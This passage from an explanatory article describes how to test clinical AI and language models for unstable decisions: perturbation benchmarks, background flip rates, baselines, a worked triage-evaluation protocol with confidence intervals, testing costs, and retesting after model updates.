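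The neural networks also made errors. One predicted a 58% risk of death for a patient with a moderate brain injury, but a 1% risk for a patient with a weaker motor response and otherwise identical scores. More advanced transformer models responded better to some vital signs but still failed to recognise very slow breathing or very high temperatures.

These reversals, in which the predicted risk falls as the patient gets sicker, are faults wherever the alert threshold lies. The 66% is less certain. The artificial patients had no observed outcomes, so two doctors reviewed 18 of the cases and the researchers labelled the other 177,489 from published ranges for vital signs. For the tests of single vital signs, the researchers set the alert threshold at about 22%. A patient with one abnormal sign and otherwise ideal values might have a true risk below that, and the model would then be right not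 to raise an alert. The cases also come from very few real patients, so 177,507 is not a sample size in the usual sense.

Pias and colleagues also warn that making a model more stable could make this problem worse. One common measure of robustness is the smallest number L for which

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. A small L means that measurement noise barely moves the score. But the limit applies to every change of that size, including a real fall in blood pressure.

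A model can still do well on both kinds of test. Of the six models in the experiment by Deb Purkayastha and colleagues, MedGemma-27B changed its answer least often when the text mentioned the patient's race and sex (16.0% of comparisons). It also succeeded most often at altering a case so that a different answer became correct (63.3% of attempts).

### Grading the change and the harm

*GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) grades both how hard a change is for a model and how much damage a changed answer does. Its benchmark has 92 questions about lung cancer, based on an American treatment guideline. Each question starts in a clean version called P0. P1 uses looser wording, such as "kidneys not great" for reduced kidney function. P2 adds medical details that shouldn't affect the decision. P3 adds a misleading premise, such as "SGLT2 inhibitors are safer, so metformin cannot be used?" (both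 are types of diabetes drug).

They report the effect of these levels on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025. On questions about what to do for a particular patient, it scored 0.62 out of 1 on the clean versions, 0.60 with irrelevant details and 0.33 with a misleading premise. Looser wording lowered scores moderately, mostly on questions where the medical evidence was incomplete.

Only 17 of the questions concern such decisions, and the average scores don't show how many answers changed. An evaluation should also report each level separately, because the levels differ in more than difficulty. When a question contains a misleading premise, the right response is to correct the user, so a model that repeated its answer to the clean question might not deserve full marks. Even P1 can change a question's meaning. If it replaces a measured kidney function with "not great", a doctor can no longer use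 that information to choose a dose.

The benchmark's scale of harm may be more useful for stability tests. The mildest grade, S1, covers irrelevant replies, and S2 covers errors that don't change the recommendation. S3 covers inferior treatment, such as a second-choice drug when the first choice is clearly suitable. S4 covers dangerous advice, such as a drug the patient must not take, and a single S4 error reduces the question's score to zero. Whenever a decision flips, a tester could grade the worse of the two answers on this scale. A change between two acceptable painkillers would then count for much less than a change from a safe drug to a dangerous one.

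### Repeating the same input

The background flip rate is the share of decisions that change between two identical runs. A tester needs this rate to work out how many flips a rewording caused.

OpenAI's HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, includes a related measure called the worst-of-k score. To compute it, the tester collects k replies to each conversation, keeps the lowest grade, and averages these grades over all conversations. If three replies to one conversation score 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, their average is 0.6 but the worst-of-3 score is 0.3. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench drops by a third. The size of the drop depends on k, since more replies give the model more chances to do badly, so a worst-of-k score is hard to interpret unless the tester states k.

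A model can also be consistently wrong, so a test of repeated runs alone can make an inaccurate model look good. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, asked GPT-5.2 to triage 566 artificial telephone cases. Without a guideline, the model chose the right level of care in 47% of cases and a level that was too urgent in 44%. Repeated runs showed that its errors were systematic.

Two models can have the same background flip rate but different patterns of instability. Suppose 3% of decisions differ between two runs. The model might depart from its usual answer 1.5% of the time for every patient, in which case two runs would differ for 2 × 0.985 × 0.015, or about 3%, of patients. Or it might always give the same answer for 94% of patients and give either answer with equal probability for the other 6%, half of whom would get different answers in two runs. Running the model ten times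 per patient would distinguish these cases.

The coin-toss pattern seems more likely for many models, because predictions tend to flip when they are near the decision threshold. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found this for Jev, a model that decides whether a written answer meets a criterion. Over five identical runs on one set of answers, about 3% of Jev's verdicts changed at least once, all in cases where its average probability was between 40% and 60%.

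This matters for the evaluation itself, because testers often use a model to grade free-text replies. In the same study, an LLM called Luna graded 82 items twice and gave the same verdict on only 71. A tester using such a grader could record a flip rate of 13% even if the clinical model had written identical replies. Testers can measure this problem by grading some replies twice.

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) tests stability without using verdicts. It converts many replies into lists of numbers and checks whether replies to the changed input differ from replies to the original by more than the model's normal variation. This works only if the distance between lists reflects the differences people see between replies, and similarity scores do not always do so.

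### Which baseline to subtract

Repeated runs on identical input are the right baseline for testing whether rewording changes a model's decisions, but not for testing whether a specific fact, such as the patient's gender, changes them, because any edit that inserts the fact also changes the text. That test needs a baseline of paraphrases that leave the fact alone. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam cases, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, it changed its answer in 14.1%. The difference of 0.8 points was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% is not evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender.

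They then reanalysed MedPerturb, an earlier benchmark from Gourabathina and colleagues that had reported effects of gender and writing style on treatment advice. When they compared the gender and style changes with paraphrases that changed a similar amount of text, only 5 of 120 tests were significant, and chance alone would produce about six at the usual 5% level. The method can detect real effects, since it found a clear gender bias in a different task, guessing people's occupations from their biographies.

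Although this result is reassuring about gender, it shows a stability problem, because a model that changes 14% of its answers after a harmless paraphrase is unstable. A tester who treated the paraphrases only as background would subtract out the instability that a stability test should find.

Yang and colleagues also point out that flip rates leave out changes that don't cross the threshold, such as a fall in the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%. Comparing probabilities detected effects much more reliably in their experiments. A tester can use changes in probability as an early warning, but the flip rate should remain the main result because patients receive the decision, not the probability.

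### A worked protocol for a triage model

Suppose a hospital wants an LLM to read patients' messages and recommend the emergency department, an appointment or care at home. The hospital has 500 old messages, and its clinicians have agreed on the right recommendation for each. One hundred of the messages describe emergencies, a higher proportion than in a normal inbox, because dangerous errors would otherwise be too rare to count.

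The team first reads a sample of real messages to see how patients' writing varies. It finds typing errors, missing capitals and everyday words in place of medical terms. It chooses everyday words for the main test because they seem most likely to cause trouble. Someone then rewords all 500 messages.

Two clinicians compare each rewording with its original, without seeing the model's answers. An entailment check can remove obvious failures beforehand, but the clinicians make the final decision. The team also mixes in 20 unmarked pairs in which it has changed a medical fact. If the clinicians approve many of these, they aren't reading closely enough for their other approvals to be reliable. The team replaces any rewording that either clinician rejects and records how many it replaced.

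It also has to settle whether 500 messages are enough. If x of n decisions flip and p = x ÷ n, a standard 95% interval (Wilson's) is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

Ten flips in 500 cases is a rate of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1% to 3.6%. One flip in 50 cases is also 2%, but the interval runs from 0.4% to 10.5%. Janiszewski and colleagues have published 50 of their triage cases for anyone to use, which is enough to detect a very unstable model but too few to show that a model is stable.

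Testing for rare, dangerous flips takes even more cases. If none occur in n cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. Finding none in 100 emergencies therefore only rules out rates above about 3%, and ruling out rates above 1% would take about 300 emergencies.

The team writes down its pass marks before running the model, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results. Rewording may add at most 2 percentage points to the background flip rate, and no rewording may move a true emergency to a less urgent level. If the team later tests other kinds of change, the limits will apply to each kind separately, not to an average like the PSS.

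The team now runs each original message twice and each reworded message once, with the settings that patients will encounter. Suppose these are the results, with each column compared with the first run:

| Change in the recommendation | Same message again | Reworded message |
|---|---|---|
| From emergency to something less urgent | 2 | 9 |
| From appointment to home | 5 | 14 |
| To something more urgent | 8 | 17 |
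| All flips | 15 (3%) | 40 (8%) |

Rewording therefore accounts for about 5 points of the 8%. To find the uncertainty, the team checks which messages flipped in both columns. If there were 8, then 32 flipped only after rewording and 7 only on repetition, so

extra flip rate = (32 − 7) ÷ 500 = 5%,

standard error = √(32 + 7 − (32 − 7)² ÷ 500) ÷ 500 = 1.2%.

The 95% interval runs from 2.6 to 7.4 points. All of it is above the 2-point limit, so the model fails.

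The subtraction identifies the cause of the flips, but the other 3 points are still a problem, because a patient who sends the same message twice and gets different advice has good reason to complain. The hospital should report all three figures.

The 5 points are also a net figure, so they can understate the effect of rewording. Suppose the model recommends the emergency department for one patient in 60% of runs with the original message and 90% with the reworded one. Two runs of the original disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), while an original and a reworded run disagree 42% of the time (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9). The difference for this patient is −6 points, although the rewording changed the advice considerably. An evaluation can detect such shifts by running both versions ten times for a random sample of patients and comparing how often each recommendation appears.

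Next, the clinicians review each flip. Suppose six of the nine messages that dropped from "emergency" described real emergencies, which makes those flips dangerous. The other three flips were corrections, because the model had been too cautious the first time. Six out of 100 emergencies is a far more alarming result than 40 flips out of 500, and it also breaks the second rule.

The protocol still needs a directional test. The team adds a warning sign, such as chest pain that has spread to the left arm, to 100 of the less urgent messages, and the clinicians confirm that each patient should now go to the emergency department. Any message that doesn't get that recommendation counts as a failure. The team reports the model's accuracy on the original and reworded messages alongside the flip rates.

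If the system can also book appointments or order tests, the evaluation needs to compare those actions as well as its written advice. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) notes that earlier studies of repeated runs had not compared the orders. Two runs could both succeed at "order a blood test" while requesting different tests.

### What the tests cost

The clinicians' review would take more resources than the model runs. Five kinds of rewording would bring the total to 3,500 replies (500 × 7, counting the two runs of the originals). If each clinician needs a minute per pair, two clinicians would spend about 17 hours between them on one kind of rewording and 83 hours on five.

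*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tested models that write computer code and found that using more altered versions of each task revealed larger worst-case losses, but with diminishing returns. Because the amount of testing rises in proportion to the number of versions, it recommends five. Five is not necessarily the right number for patient messages, but a hospital can use the same method and stop adding versions when the worst-case result levels off.

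A hospital might also save money by testing fewer kinds of change, but the medical evidence suggests that it matters which kinds it tests. Colourful language changed triage advice about twice as often as most other alterations did, whereas *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) found that different perturbations had much the same effect on general benchmarks. One or two kinds would be enough if the benchmark result held in medicine. Since it may not, a small pilot with many kinds of change, followed by a full test of the most damaging ones, seems a sensible compromise.

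Models that use tables of clinical data take less work to test. The noise test by Zhang, Tran and Weng requires no retraining, and it can score a model by a low percentile of its results, such as the 25th, instead of the average. Once an expert has decided which changes are realistic, software can apply them to every patient.

### Tuning to a known battery

A developer who knows the stability tests can train a model to pass them. This is useful if the model learns to ignore rewording in general, but it may learn to ignore only the rewordings in the tests. Even training on rotated photographs didn't make Young and colleagues' skin-cancer model fully stable under rotation.

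Public catalogues such as *perturber* make results comparable, but they also show developers what to train on. A tester can guard against this by publishing the kinds of change but not the test messages, writing new rewordings for each evaluation, and keeping one or two kinds of change secret. If the flip rate is 2% for the published kinds and 8% for the hidden ones, the developer has probably tuned the model to the test, though the hidden kinds may also be harder. To check, the tester should compare the same two figures for a model whose developer never saw the test battery.

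Directional tests also give some protection. The easiest way to lower a flip rate is to make the model less responsive, but a model tuned that way should start to miss the warning signs these tests add.

### Testing again after an update

A stability result applies only to the model version and instructions that were tested. Companies often offer hosted models under a name that always points to the latest version, so the model can change even if the hospital changes nothing. For example, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* requested "jev-latest" in its main runs and didn't record which version answered. A hospital should ask for a fixed version where the company offers one, and log the version with every test result.

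The model also needs a new test when the hospital changes its own instructions. Xian and colleagues list rewriting the prompt as a low-cost change that users can make themselves, whereas changing the model's weights is expensive and only the provider can do it. They suggest using robustness tests to pick the more reliable prompt. The team in the triage example could try three prompts on half of its messages and then test the best one on the other half. If it used the same messages for both steps, the chosen prompt's flip rate would probably look lower than it really is.

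After an update, the team can reuse the approved rewordings, so the clinicians only have to review the new flips. The team should also compare the two versions' decisions on the original messages. Suppose accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, but 12% of decisions change, all of them between right and wrong. Then the new version corrects the advice for 7% of patients but gives wrong advice to 5% whom the old version would have advised correctly. That 5% is 25 patients in 500, and the team should check how many of them are emergencies before it switches.
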